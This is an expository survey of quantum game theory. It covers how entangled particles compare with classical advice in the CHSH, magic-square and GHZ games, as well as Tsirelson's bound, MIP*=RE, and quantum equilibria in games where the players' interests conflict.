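Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, extends communication equilibrium to a mediator who talks with the players throughout the game. At every stage, players report what they have newly learned, and the mediator uses their reports to recommend an action to each. Such a mediator can achieve everything an autonomous device can, and an autonomous device can achieve everything that advice given before the game can.

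The basic definition of communication equilibrium requires only that no player expects, before the game begins, to gain by lying or disobeying. It therefore allows empty threats, in which the mediator would recommend retaliation that nobody would carry out. Myerson's stricter version, sequential communication equilibrium, rules these out by requiring that no player could ever expect to gain by lying or disobeying, even after events that should have had zero probability.

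## What can entangled particles do that shared randomness cannot?

A mediator who knows both players' types can produce patterns of actions that shared randomness cannot. Players who hold entangled particles can come close to some of these patterns, and match others exactly, without anyone learning both types. The effect is easiest to see when all players receive the same payoff. Nobody can then gain by departing from the best strategy available to the group, because a gain for one would be a gain for all, so we only need to ask which patterns the players can produce.

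### A game that no plan always wins

The standard example is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who published the inequality behind it in 1969. Row and Column each have type A or type B, with all four combinations equally likely, and each answers +1 or −1. They win if they give the same answer when both have type A and different answers otherwise. A belief-invariant mediator could produce this left-and-right pattern.

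A plan that fixes an answer for each type of each player can win for at most three of the four combinations of types. For any such plan, multiplying the two players' answers for each combination and then multiplying the four products together gives +1, because each answer appears twice. But a plan that always won would need one product of +1 and three of −1, which multiply to −1. If Row always answers +1 and Column always answers −1, they fail only when both have type A, so they win 3/4 of the time. Shared randomness lets the players choose a plan by lottery, but their average score still can't exceed 3/4 because no plan scores higher than that.

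Physicists usually score the game by counting +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and adding the averages for the four combinations. Every plan fails once or three times, so its total is 2 or −2, and shared randomness can't push the total outside that range. Limits like this are called Bell inequalities, after the physicist John Bell, who found the first one in 1964. Brunner and Linden (2012) point out in *Bell nonlocality and Bayesian game theory* that a player's average payoff in any Bayesian game has the same mathematical form as the totals that Bell inequalities limit. When each player has two types and two actions, there are eight CHSH inequalities. According to Milchtaich, Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that a belief-invariant behaviour is local exactly when it satisfies all eight.

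### Spin and entangled pairs

About a century ago, the Stern–Gerlach experiment sent silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field. Each atom acts like a tiny magnet, so classical physics predicts that the field will deflect different atoms by different amounts. Instead, half the atoms went up and half went down, all by the same amount. The property behind this is called spin. An experimenter can measure it along any direction by turning the magnet, and always gets one of two results. The atom's spin is a qubit, the simplest quantum system.

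Repeating a measurement gives the same result. But suppose an atom goes up in a vertical measurement and the experimenter then measures its horizontal spin. Another vertical measurement will give up or down with equal probability, because the horizontal measurement has erased the earlier result. Measurements that disturb each other in this way are called incompatible. In quantum mechanics, an atom never has a definite vertical spin and a definite horizontal spin at the same time.

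The angle between two measurements determines how often their results agree. An atom that has just gone up along one direction will go up along another with probability cos²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the directions. This is 1 at 0°, about 0.854 at 45°, 1/2 at 90° and 0 at 180°.

Some processes produce two particles with linked spins. Milchtaich's example is a particle without spin that decays into an electron and a positron. When measured along any direction, each particle goes up half the time and down half the time, but if both players measure along the same direction, one always gets up and the other down. Once Row has got "up", Column's particle behaves as if it had just gone down along Row's direction, so if Column measures at an angle θ to Row, their results differ with probability cos²(θ/2). The pair is in an entangled state, which nobody could prepare by working on each particle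 separately, even with shared randomness.

In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that each particle must have a definite spin along every direction from the start, because a measurement in one place could not change a particle far away. If they were right, each pair would give the players a plan fixed in advance, and they could not win the CHSH game more than 3/4 of the time.

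### Winning 85% of the time

Row and Column each take one particle of a pair. They agree to measure along these directions, given as angles in a single plane, and to answer +1 for up and −1 for down:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row measures at** | 90° | 0° |
| **Column measures at** | −45° | 45° |

When the players should give different answers, their directions are 45° apart, so their answers differ with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 0.854. When both have type A, their directions are 135° apart, so their answers differ with probability 0.146 and match with probability 0.854. The players therefore win about 85% of the time whatever their types. *Coordination Games With Quantum Information* (Karguine, 2004) works through the same version of the game and writes the probability in radians, as cos²(π/8).

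This is Bell's argument against Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. The particles' results cannot all have been settled in advance, unless the particles influence each other at a distance or their state at the source is correlated with what the players will measure. Experiments have repeatedly confirmed the quantum predictions.

### Why no message passes

Row cannot use the particles to tell Column anything. Suppose Column measures at 45° and Row has type B. Half the time Row gets "up", and Column then gets "up" with probability 0.146. The other half of the time Row gets "down", and Column gets "up" with probability 0.854. Column therefore gets "up" half the time overall. If Row has type A and measures at 90° instead, the calculation is the same, so Column's result gives no information about Row's type.

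Karguine proves that quantum advice is belief-invariant for every entangled state and every measurement. Quantum mechanics represents each possible result of a measurement by a matrix, a square table of numbers. The matrices for all the results of a measurement add up to the same total whichever measurement is made, so when we average over Row's results, Row's choice of measurement does not affect Column's probabilities.

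The two measurements can also happen so close together in time and so far apart in space that light could not travel from one to the other. According to relativity, observers moving in different directions may then disagree about which measurement came first, so neither can have caused the other.

The players do learn something about each other's answers. If Row has type A and gets +1, Row can infer that Column will probably answer +1 if it has type A and −1 if it has type B. But Row still thinks Column's two types are equally likely.

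### Tsirelson's limit

In 1980 the mathematician Boris Tsirelson proved that players cannot win the CHSH game more often than this, whatever entangled state and measurements they use. He later proved a theorem that explains why, and *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) restates it. For any entangled state and any measurements with results +1 and −1, we can assign each type of each player an arrow of length one, so that the average product of the two players' answers is the cosine of the angle between the arrows for their types.

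Let u<sub>A</sub> and u<sub>B</sub> be Row's arrows, and v<sub>A</sub> and v<sub>B</sub> Column's. The total score is then

u<sub>A</sub> · (v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub>) − u<sub>B</sub> · (v<sub>A</sub> + v<sub>B</sub>),

where the dot means the product of two arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The total is largest when u<sub>A</sub> points the same way as v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub>, and u<sub>B</sub> points the opposite way to v<sub>A</sub> + v<sub>B</sub>. It then equals the sum of the lengths of v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub> and v<sub>A</sub> + v<sub>B</sub>. These are the diagonals of a rhombus with sides of length one, and the squares of their lengths always add up to 4. Their sum is therefore at most 2√2, which requires a square. Column's two measurement directions above are accordingly at right angles. For a fixed plan, all the arrows lie along one line,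 so the rhombus is flat, with diagonals of 2 and 0, and the total is at most 2.

A rule that only forbids messages between the players would allow stronger correlations than entangled particles can produce. The physicists Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich described a hypothetical pair of boxes, one for each player. Each player enters their own type and reads off an answer. The two answers always win the CHSH game, but each answer is +1 half the time whatever the other player entered, so neither player can use the boxes to send a message. The boxes could replace a belief-invariant mediator. Quantum mechanics rules them out, and no known physical process behaves this way.

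| Resource | Highest total | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Shared randomness | 2 | 0.75 |
| Entangled particles | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 | 0.854 |
| Popescu–Rohrlich boxes | 4 | 1 |

### When entanglement helps, and by how much

Karguine proves that entanglement can help only if the shared payoff depends on both players' types. Suppose it depends only on Row's type. Column's answers reveal nothing about Row's type, so the players can use shared randomness to draw Column's answer in advance, and both see it. Row then picks an answer with the same probabilities the particles would have given for Row's type and Column's answer. This gives the same average payoff as the particles.

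Whether players gain an advantage also depends on the state they share. Wang and colleagues note that every entangled state that is pure, meaning not a random mixture of other states, gives an advantage in some game with a common payoff. Separable states never do, because shared randomness can reproduce any results that players get by measuring them. Some entangled states with a lot of randomness mixed in also give no advantage in these games.

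The size of the advantage varies with the game. Cleve and colleagues describe a game in which two players claim to have coloured the points on a ring with two colours so that neighbouring points always differ. This is impossible if the number of points is odd. A referee asks each player for the colour of one point, either the same point or two neighbouring ones. On a ring of 15 points, players with a shared plan lose one game in 30, while entangled players lose about one in 365.

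In this game and in CHSH, winning depends only on whether two yes-or-no answers match. Players who answer at random win the CHSH game half the time. The best plan without entanglement adds 0.25 to that probability, and the best plan with entanglement adds 0.354, which is √2 times as much. Cleve and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, the gain over random answers with entanglement is at most about 1.78 times the gain without it.

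If two players give only yes-or-no answers and can win every time with entanglement, they can provably win every time without it. In a two-player game that can be won every time only with entanglement, at least one player must therefore have more than two possible answers.

### The magic square

In the magic square game, devised by the physicists David Mermin and Asher Peres, a referee picks one row and one column of a three-by-three table at random. The referee tells Row only the row and Column only the column. Each player fills in their three cells with +1 or −1. Row's numbers must multiply to +1 and Column's to −1. The players win if they put the same number in the cell they share.

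If the players' plans always won, both players would fill in the same table, with each row multiplying to +1 and each column to −1. No such table exists, because the product of all nine numbers would be +1 by rows and −1 by columns. The players can agree on eight cells, for example by filling the first row with +1, +1, +1, the second with −1, −1, +1, and the first two cells of the third with +1, +1. Row then has to write +1 in the last cell, and Column has to write −1. They win 8/9 of the time, and no plan does better.

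With two entangled pairs they can win every time. Each player holds one particle from pair 1 and one from pair 2. Z₁ and X₁ are the vertical and horizontal spin of the particle from pair 1, and Z₂ and X₂ are those of the particle from pair 2. Column turns the magnet round, so that the same measurement on the same pair gives both players the same result. They use this table:

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
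|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₁Z₂ |
| **Middle row** | −X₂ | −X₁ | X₁X₂ |
| **Bottom row** | Z₁X₂ | X₁Z₂ | |

A minus sign means the player writes down the opposite of the result. An entry such as Z₁X₂ is a single measurement that shows whether the two results are equal (+1) or different (−1) without showing either one. Each player measures the first two cells of their row or column and works out the third from the rule for products. In the eight cells with an entry, both players' numbers then follow the table, so the numbers agree.

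In the empty cell, Row writes Z₁X₂ times X₁Z₂, and Column writes minus Z₁Z₂ times X₁X₂. If these symbols stood for ordinary numbers, both players would be multiplying the same four numbers, and Column's minus sign would make them disagree. But in quantum mechanics the symbols stand for matrices, and the order of multiplication can change the result. The matrix for vertical spin has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and the one for horizontal spin has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Vertical times horizontal gives the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), while the reverse order gives (0, −1) and (1, 0), the same matrix with every sign reversed.

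Row's and Column's products have the matrices for pair 1 in the same order, but Row's has X₂ before Z₂ and Column's has the reverse. Swapping X₂ and Z₂ introduces one minus sign, which cancels Column's minus sign, so the players write the same number.

This works because vertical and horizontal spin are incompatible. If a particle had a definite value for each, the symbols would be ordinary numbers and the players would lose whenever their row and column crossed in the corner. Row can still fill in the bottom row, because Z₁X₂ and X₁Z₂ are compatible. Reversing their order swaps the matrices of both particles, and each swap introduces a minus sign, so the two signs cancel.

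In the GHZ game, named after the physicists Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger, who devised the experiment behind it, three players each answer +1 or −1. Each player has type I or II, and the number of players with type I is always odd. If all three have type I, their answers must multiply to +1. If only one does, they must multiply to −1. The four possible combinations of types are equally likely. Multiplying the four requirements together gives the same contradiction as in the CHSH game, so no plan wins more than 3/4 of the time. Players who share three entangled particles win every time if those of type I measure spin along one horizontal direction and those of type II measure it along the horizontal direction at right angles to the first. Every plan is certain to fail for some combination of types, so a single result can refute a given plan, whereas in the CHSH game players using plans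 and players using entangled particles differ only in how often they win.

### Is entanglement a forbidden link?

In October 2004 the economist Steven Landsburg presented a version of the CHSH game on the blog Marginal Revolution. A coin toss decides whether each player is asked "Do you like cats?" or "Do you like dogs?" They win if their answers differ, unless both are asked about dogs; then their answers must match. He wrote that "game theory changes dramatically when players have access to quantum technology".

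Daniel (2004), in *Econophysicobabble*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, replied that he could beat 85% by writing his question and answer on a notepad and showing it to Landsburg. He argued that a game without communication must forbid every link between the players' choices, and that economists have no reason to care whether the link is a conversation, a carrier pigeon or an entangled particle. Landsburg answered that the particles transmit no information. The referee could separate the players by any distance and any barrier and still couldn't force them to choose independently.

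Two days later, in *Raining cats and dogs …* (2004), Daniel imagined a butler. The other player answers at random. The butler sees that player's question and answer, walks to Daniel's office, sees his question and tells him what to say. Daniel can't tell from the instruction what the other player heard or said, so by Landsburg's standard no information has passed. But it would be odd to say that players who send a butler back and forth are not communicating.

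The butler example shows that belief-invariant advice can depend on communication behind the scenes. But the butler has to learn one player's question and carry it to the other player's room, while entangled particles work even when nothing could make that trip in time. One commenter, Walt Pohl, thought both sides had a point, since ordinary communication can simulate entanglement, but games with entanglement have their own restrictions, which make them worth studying. Landsburg agreed.

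Daniel's definition is also too strict. He required the players to act on independent information, which would rule out a coin toss that both players see, and therefore all of Aumann's correlated equilibria. Another commenter, Cosma, pointed out that the fair comparison is between entangled particles and shared classical signals. Landsburg replied, correctly, that classical signals don't help in this game, so 3/4 is still the best the players can do without entanglement. Daniel's point about practice was stronger. When another commenter asked for a plausible real situation in which this would matter, Landsburg could not name one.

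### Behaviour that signals cannot explain

Brandenburger (2007), in *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?*, asked a more general question. Suppose an observer sees two players whose actions are linked. Can the observer always explain this by saying that they chose separately after seeing correlated signals? If the players have no types, the answer is yes, because each signal can simply name the player's action. With types, Brandenburger proved that it can be no. His example, adapted from a result by the physicist Lucien Hardy, has Row choosing up or down and Column choosing left or right:

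- If both have type A, they sometimes play up and left.
- If Row has type A and Column has type B, they never play up and right.
- If Row has type B and Column has type A, they never play down and left.
- If both have type B, they never play up and left.

Suppose the players follow signals. The signals must sometimes lead a type-A Row to play up and a type-A Column to play left. With those same signals, a type-B Column must also play left, since a type-A Row and a type-B Column never play up and right. A type-B Row must play up, since a type-B Row and a type-A Column never play down and left. But then two type-B players would play up and left, which never happens. Unlike the argument about the CHSH game, this one depends only on which outcomes sometimes happen and which never do.

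The proof needs two conditions, which match those in Bell's theorem. The players must choose independently given their types and signals, and the signals must be independent of the types. If we drop either condition, the pattern can be explained. Entangled particles can also produce it.

Brandenburger concludes that coordination is sometimes a basic fact about how people behave, not reducible to individual choices. If he is right, cooperative game theory, in which groups choose jointly, would not reduce to the theory of separate choices. He thinks the pattern makes sense even without quantum devices, because players might talk after learning their types. Row might say, "If you choose left, I won't choose up." But a game theorist could treat that conversation as individual moves in a larger game. The theorem shows only that signals independent of the types are not enough to produce the pattern,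 so it does not rule out an explanation based on individual choices.

### Finding the best quantum score

In some games, two players each give a yes-or-no answer, and all that matters about the answers is whether they match. Cleve and colleagues show that a computer can calculate how well players with entangled particles can do in these games, to any desired accuracy, by finding the best arrows from Tsirelson's theorem in polynomial time. Finding the best classical plan for the same games is NP-hard.

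In other games, players may keep improving their score by sharing larger entangled states, and there is no general rule for how large the states need to be. A computer can search through larger and larger states, and the best score it finds will approach the true limit, but the search may never show how close that score is. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\*=RE*, proved that no algorithm can solve this problem for all games, even if there are only two players and the best score is guaranteed to be either 1 or at most 1/2.

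Ji and colleagues' proof turns any computer program into a game. If the program halts, entangled players can win with certainty, and if it runs for ever, they can win at most half the time. An algorithm that could tell these games apart would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed no algorithm can do. To build the game, Ji and colleagues start from a series of games in which the players can be sure of winning game n only if the program halts within n steps. They then compress the series so that game n covers 2ⁿ steps but the referee can still run it quickly. Each further compression covers far more steps and forces the players to share larger entangled states. Compressing the final game gives the same game back, so it covers any number of steps.

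The title of their paper equates two classes of problems. RE contains the problems for which a computer can eventually confirm a "yes" answer. MIP\* contains the problems that a referee with limited computing time can settle by questioning players who share entanglement but cannot talk to one another. Entanglement can help players deceive a referee. Cleve and colleagues turn the magic square into a logical formula with no solution, yet entangled players can pass a test meant to check that they have one. But with suitable questions, the referee can also use the players' entanglement to check much longer calculations. Without entanglement, the referee can settle only problems that some algorithm could solve given enough time.

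The theorem shows that no single procedure can determine, for every game, how close a given quantum strategy is to the best. We can still know the best quantum score for a particular game, as we do for CHSH. With classical advice, an advisor can always find the best score by trying every plan, though this may take a very long time.

The result also settled a question in physics that Tsirelson had raised. Physicists can describe separated players by giving each player a separate system, or by letting both measure one large system and requiring only that Row's measurements are compatible with Column's. Computers can approach the best score from below in the first description and from above in the second. If the two descriptions always gave the same best score, the two searches would meet, and running both would give the algorithm that Ji and colleagues had ruled out. The best scores must therefore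 differ in some games, and Ji and colleagues construct one in which players can reach a score of 1 only under the second description. Combined with earlier results, this also refuted a conjecture in pure mathematics that went back to a 1976 paper by Alain Connes.

*MIPco=coRE* (2025) settled the question for the second description, where a computer can eventually confirm that players fall short of a perfect score, but no algorithm can always confirm that they reach one. *Gap-preserving reductions and RE-completeness of independent set games* (2025) is part of a continuing effort to find which simpler families of games are just as hard. The difficulty depends on perfect entanglement, since *Nonlocal games with noisy maximally entangled states are decidable* (2021) proves that the problem becomes solvable if the players can share only noisy copies of a maximally entangled state.

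## Do quantum signals help players whose interests conflict?

Players with conflicting interests, unlike those with a common payoff, may be tempted not to use their particles as agreed. Entanglement cannot help them in a game like Chicken, but it sometimes can in games with private information.

### One action and no secrets

Suppose two drivers in Chicken each measure one particle of an entangled pair and turn the result into an action. This gives each cell of the payoff table some probability. An ordinary advisor could draw a cell with those same probabilities and tell each driver only their own action. If a driver could gain by disobeying this advisor, that driver could also gain with the particles, by measuring as agreed and then taking the other action. So if neither driver can gain by deviating when they use the particles, the advisor's distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Deckelbaum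 (2011), in *Quantum Correlated Equilibria in Classical Complete Information Games*, proves this for any number of players.

Dahl and Landsburg (2011), in *Quantum Strategies*, credit the economist David Levine with observing that quantum equilibria in games of full information are always correlated equilibria. Levine argued that quantum games therefore offer economists nothing new. His objection is correct for these games. Entangled drivers in Chicken can average at most 5¼ each, as they could with a classical device. The physics supports this, because each driver makes only one kind of measurement, and Brunner and Linden note that a Bell test needs observers who can choose between several.

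### Quantised games

Many physicists have nevertheless reported quantum solutions to ordinary games. In 1999 Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein described a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each suspect receives one of two entangled particles, performs an operation on it and returns it to a referee, who measures both and works out the payoffs. Some operations stand for keeping quiet and informing. Another, called Q, has no counterpart in the original game. Van Enk and Pike, in *Classical Rules in Quantum Games*, wrote its effects into an ordinary payoff table. With Osborne's payoffs it looks like this:

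| | Quiet | Inform | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Inform** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Q** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Informing is no longer an equilibrium, because a suspect who expects the other to inform can get 3 by playing Q. Both playing Q is an equilibrium that gives each suspect 2. But the suspects could play this game without any quantum mechanics, by each ticking one of three boxes on a form. Van Enk and Pike conclude that quantising a game creates a new game and solves that instead of the original.

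This also settles an apparent disagreement with Bleiler (2008), who holds in *A Formalism for Quantum Games and an Application* that a quantised Prisoner's Dilemma has equilibria with better payoffs than any correlated equilibrium of the original. He is right, since the original's only correlated equilibrium pays each suspect 1, but the suspects need the extra move to reach the better payoffs. The same caution applies to *Quenching Speculation in Quantum Markets via Entangled Neural Traders* (2026), in which entangling the players' valuations removes an equilibrium where a commodity loses its value, because the underlying game is also quantised.

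The way players communicate their moves can by itself change a game. *Quantum Game Theory* (Landsburg, 2011) retells an example by David Meyer. A hidden penny starts heads up. Player 1 may flip it, then Player 2, then Player 1 again, and Player 1 wins if it ends heads up. With an ordinary penny, each player can win half the time by flipping at random. If the penny is a quantum particle, Player 1 can turn its spin sideways, along the axis of Player 2's flip. The flip then changes nothing, so Player 1 can turn the spin back and always win. If Player 1 instead signalled the two moves with two separate pennies, this strategy would not help.

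Van Enk and Pike exempted from their criticism games that use correlations strong enough to violate Bell inequalities. The quantised games they criticised don't use such correlations, because the particles come back to one place for the final measurement.

### What an advisor can do that particles cannot

Some correlated equilibria stop being equilibria when particles replace the advisor, because a player can choose how to measure a particle instead of just receiving a recommended action. Suppose two particles replace the equal-thirds device for Chicken, in the simplest entangled state that reproduces it when both drivers measure vertically, with "up" for yield and "down" for drive on. If both do measure vertically, each averages 5. But if Row alone tilts the measuring magnet by 45° in the right direction, Row averages 5.14, Column's average falls to 3.72, and the drivers crash in about one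 meeting in twenty. Row could not gain this way with an advisor, because no way of changing the advice after hearing it raises Row's payoff.

A larger entangled state sometimes removes the temptation. Deckelbaum proved that it doesn't always, using a game in which two players get 6 each if they choose different actions and nothing otherwise. An advisor using the equal-thirds probabilities can have them choose different actions two times in three. This is an equilibrium, though a poor one, and no pure entangled state of any size reproduces it, because some player could always gain by measuring differently.

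The result depends on the state being pure. If someone instead prepared one of three unentangled pairs at random, one for each outcome, and kept the draw secret, the players could do no better than obey. But that person would be a trusted advisor, and Deckelbaum wanted to do without one.

### Games in stages

The equivalence with ordinary advice also fails when players move in turn. Deckelbaum adds a fourth player to the three-player GHZ game, who chooses the others' types and does worst when they win. A classical advisor has to settle an answer for every type in advance, even if each player hears only the answer for their own type. Every such plan loses on at least one of the four combinations of types. Even if the advisor randomizes among plans, the three players therefore lose on some combination at least a quarter of the time, and the fourth player would choose it. If the three share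 entangled particles, they can win on every combination.

Entangled particles can also do worse than classical advice. In Myerson's game, Player 1 gives up a guaranteed payoff of 3 and goes in only because the result of the coin toss is still unknown. If the players receive entangled particles at the start in place of the toss, Player 1 can measure early and leave when the result is bad. Deckelbaum uses a game of this form to show that advice given only when needed can achieve outcomes that entangled particles cannot.

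### Measuring after learning one's type

Private information has the same effect as the stages in the GHZ example, because a player can wait to learn their type before choosing what to measure. Game theorists usually rewrite a Bayesian game as an ordinary game in which each action is a complete plan for all of a player's types. Levine's objection would cover Bayesian games too if this worked for quantum players, but Dahl and Landsburg show that it doesn't. A player can choose a measurement for each type but carries out only one. If the measurements disturb each other, their results may have no joint probabilities, and then no lottery over plans describes what the player does.

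A quantum correlated equilibrium is therefore defined in terms of measurements. The players share a quantum state and agree on a measurement for each type and an action for each result. Let p(s, t) be the probability that Row has type s and Column type t, and let Q(r, c | s, t) be the probability that the agreed measurements lead to actions r and c. If Row measures or acts differently, Q changes to some Q′. The agreement is an equilibrium for Row if, for every such change,

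Σ p(s, t) × [Q(r, c | s, t) − Q′(r, c | s, t)] × u(r, c; s, t) ≥ 0, summing over all types and actions,

and the matching condition holds for Column. Every correlated equilibrium meets this definition, since particles can carry classical signals. *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information* (2016) places the quantum outcomes between those of classical advice and those of belief-invariant advice, and notes that the CHSH game separates all three.

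La Mura gave an early version of the definition in *Correlated Equilibria of Classical Strategic Games with Quantum Signals*, where the game is classical and only the signals are quantum. In La Mura's example, two players each have type A, B or C, with all nine combinations equally likely, and each says yes or no. If their answers match, they each get 9 when their types differ and lose 900 when their types are the same. If their answers differ, they get nothing.

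With classical signals, players of the same type must always give opposite answers to avoid disaster. For example, Row could say yes as A or B and no as C, while Column does the reverse. They then agree in four of the nine combinations of types, for an average payoff of 4, and no classical advice does better. Suppose instead that they share a pair of opposite spins, and each measures along one of three directions 120° apart, depending on type. Players of the same type then never agree, and players of different types agree three times in four, so the average payoff is 6/9 × 3/4 × 9 = 4½. La Mura describes the directions as perpendicular, but this must be a slip, since players of different types would then agree only half the time and the average payoff would be 3.

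The players' interests don't conflict here. If equipment errors made players of the same type agree even once in 600 such meetings, the penalty would cancel the gain.

### Payoffs as Bell scores

A player's average payoff has the same form as a Bell score, so any weighted sum of the two players' average payoffs does too. Brunner and Linden use this to show that entanglement can matter even when neither player's own payoff exceeds its classical maximum. In one of their games, the players answer as in the CHSH game, but only one of them gains 4 for a win or loses 4 for a failure. That player is Row if Row has type B and Column if Row has type A.

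Either player could average 2 if the other cooperated, but with classical advice their averages can sum to at most 2, the CHSH limit. With entangled particles and the usual measurement angles, each player averages √2, or about 1.41, for a total of about 2.83.

These payoffs are possible but not stable. Column has points at stake only when Row has type A, so Column can measure along the direction Row uses for that type, reverse the answer when necessary, and win every time Row has that type. Column's average payoff then rises to 2 and Row's falls to 0.

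Brunner and Linden also describe two companies that decide separately whether to bid for a piece of land. One knows the cost of extracting a resource from it, and the other knows how much of that resource is already on the market. Each company earns at most 1.5 with classical advice and about 1.537 with entangled particles. The quantum strategy is an equilibrium, but the companies split all profits equally, so their interests again do not conflict.

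### A conflict that particles ease

Pappa, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *Nonlocality and conflicting interest games*, combined the CHSH game with the Battle of the Sexes. Each player has type A or B, with all four combinations equally likely, and chooses left or right:

| | Not both type A, Column left | Not both type A, Column right | Both type A, Column left | Both type A, Column right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
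| **Row left** | 1, ½ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ¾, ¾ |
| **Row right** | 0, 0 | ½, 1 | ¾, ¾ | 0, 0 |

The players need to match unless both have type A, when they need to differ. Row prefers to match on left and Column on right. Without advice, Pappa and colleagues find three equilibria:

| Row's plan | Column's plan | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | Right as A, left as B | 11/16 | 7/16 |
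| Left as A, right as B | Always right | 7/16 | 11/16 |
| Right as A, left as B | Left as A, right as B | 9/16 | 9/16 |

An equilibrium is fair if it gives both players the same payoff. With a classical advisor, any plan fails for at least one of the four combinations of types. The players' payoffs sum to 1½ when the plan succeeds, so their joint payoff is at most ¾ × 1½ = 9/8. A fair equilibrium therefore gives each player at most 9/16.

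If the players share entangled particles, measure them at the CHSH angles and reverse Column's answers, they succeed about 85.4% of the time. They match on left as often as on right, so each player's average payoff is ¾ × 0.854 = 0.640, about 14% more than 9/16.

Row cannot tilt the results towards left by changing the angle, because the particles produce left and right matches equally often at any angle. Row's payoff is therefore always ¾ times the chance of success, which the agreed angles maximise. Ignoring the particle and always playing left would give Row only ½ as type B and 7/16 as type A. Pappa and colleagues confirmed by computer that neither player can gain by measuring differently, and that no fair quantum equilibrium gives a higher payoff.

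They also ran the game on a commercial source of entangled photons, an imperfect one that gave a win rate of 83% in the ordinary CHSH game. From the photon counts they calculated payoffs of 0.621 for Row and 0.625 for Column, a total of 1.246, which is above the classical limit of 1.125. The experiment tested the physics of the game but not players' incentives, since no people were choosing measurements to earn more. *Two-player conflicting interest Bayesian games and Bell nonlocality* (2015) presents three more games in which quantum advice eases a conflict.

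### Would the favoured player agree?

Row earns 0.640 with the particles but 11/16, or about 0.688, in the classical equilibrium that favours Row. If Row expects that equilibrium, Row has no reason to accept the particles.

Roy, Mukherjee and colleagues (2016), in *Nonlocal correlations*, looked for quantum strategies that give both players more than an unfair equilibrium does. In the game above, a partially entangled pair can give Row 0.707 and Column 0.516, compared with 0.688 and 0.438 in the classical equilibrium that favours Row. These strategies are not an equilibrium, because Column can raise its payoff to 0.521 by measuring at other angles. Row then gets 0.698, so both players still do better than in the classical equilibrium, but nothing guarantees that they will keep playing this way.

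Rai and Paul (2017), in *Strong quantum solutions in conflicting-interest Bayesian games*, set a higher standard. The quantum equilibrium must give each player more than that player could get in any classical correlated equilibrium. They altered the payoff table so that some cells favour Column, and argued that a range of the resulting games meets this standard.

Their proof contains a mistake. It assumes that no advisor can ever get Column to play right as type A and left as type B, because Column would do better to play left always. This is true if Row always plays left, but the advisor can occasionally give Row another plan, which makes disobeying costly for Column. In one of the games that Rai and Paul single out, the following advice is a correlated equilibrium:

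- In ten draws out of twelve, Row always plays left, and Column plays right as A and left as B.
- In one draw, Column has the same plan, but Row plays left as A and right as B.
- In one draw, Row has that second plan and Column always plays right.

Row averages 0.492 from this advice and only 0.480 from the particles. Similar advice defeats the claim for the rest of their range.

A game with a milder conflict does meet their standard. Suppose we replace the payoffs of 1 and ½ in Pappa and colleagues' table with 0.8 and 0.7. Row still prefers left and Column still prefers right. No plan succeeds for more than three of the four combinations of types, and no payoff exceeds 0.8, so classical advice can never give either player more than 0.6. The quantum equilibrium still gives each of them 0.640, so neither would prefer any classical equilibrium.

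### Gains without limit

The gains described so far are at most 14%. Groisman, Mc Gettrick and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Quantum Information Can Improve Social Welfare* that quantum advice can improve on the welfare from classical advice by an unlimited factor. They built their games from graph states, which are entangled states of many particles linked in a network.

A game made of many GHZ games shows how this can happen. Thirty players form ten groups of three, and each group plays the GHZ game with its own types. If any group fails, everyone gets nothing. If all the groups succeed, players who answered +1 get 1 and players who answered −1 get ½. Everyone would rather answer +1, but when a group's answers must multiply to −1, at least one member has to answer −1.

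With classical advice, each group succeeds at most ¾ of the time. All ten succeed at most (¾)¹⁰ of the time, or about 5.6%, so welfare is at most 0.056. With entangled particles, every group succeeds and each player answers +1 half the time, so welfare averages ¾. Nobody can gain by measuring differently, because the other two members' results determine the winning answer, which is +1 only half the time. As more groups are added, the classical limit falls towards zero while quantum welfare stays at ¾.

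In all these games, the players' total payoff is a Bell score that entangled particles can raise above its classical limit. In Pappa and colleagues' game, for instance, the total is 1½ times the chance of success. Players who share entangled particles can therefore get more in total than classical players could, even if a court enforced whatever plan the classical players chose. The particles increase the total, and the players' incentives only have to preserve that increase. Milchtaich defines quantum advantage more broadly, as the additional equilibrium outcomes that quantum mechanisms make possible, even if the total doesn't exceed what an enforced classical plan could achieve.

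## Can a quantum signal help by hiding information?

In the games so far, entangled particles help because they correlate the players' actions more strongly than any classical plan can. A quantum signal can also help when a classical device could produce the same pattern of actions, but only by revealing too much to the players. In the two-coin game, for instance, players follow the coin for their own type only if they cannot see the other coin. A type-unaware device has to show each player both coins because it has no access to the players' types. A particle can carry an answer for each type, and reading one answer destroys the other.

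### A pattern that classical signals cannot sustain

Milchtaich demonstrates this with a game in which each player has type A or B, with all four combinations equally likely. Both players receive the same payoff:

| | Same type, Column plays +1 | Same type, Column plays −1 | Different types, Column plays +1 | Different types, Column plays −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays +1** | 0 | 4 | 15 | 0 |
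| **Row plays −1** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the players want to act with these probabilities:

| | Same type, Column plays +1 | Same type, Column plays −1 | Different types, Column plays +1 | Different types, Column plays −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays +1** | 9/68 | 25/68 | 32/68 | 2/68 |
| **Row plays −1** | 25/68 | 9/68 | 2/68 | 32/68 |

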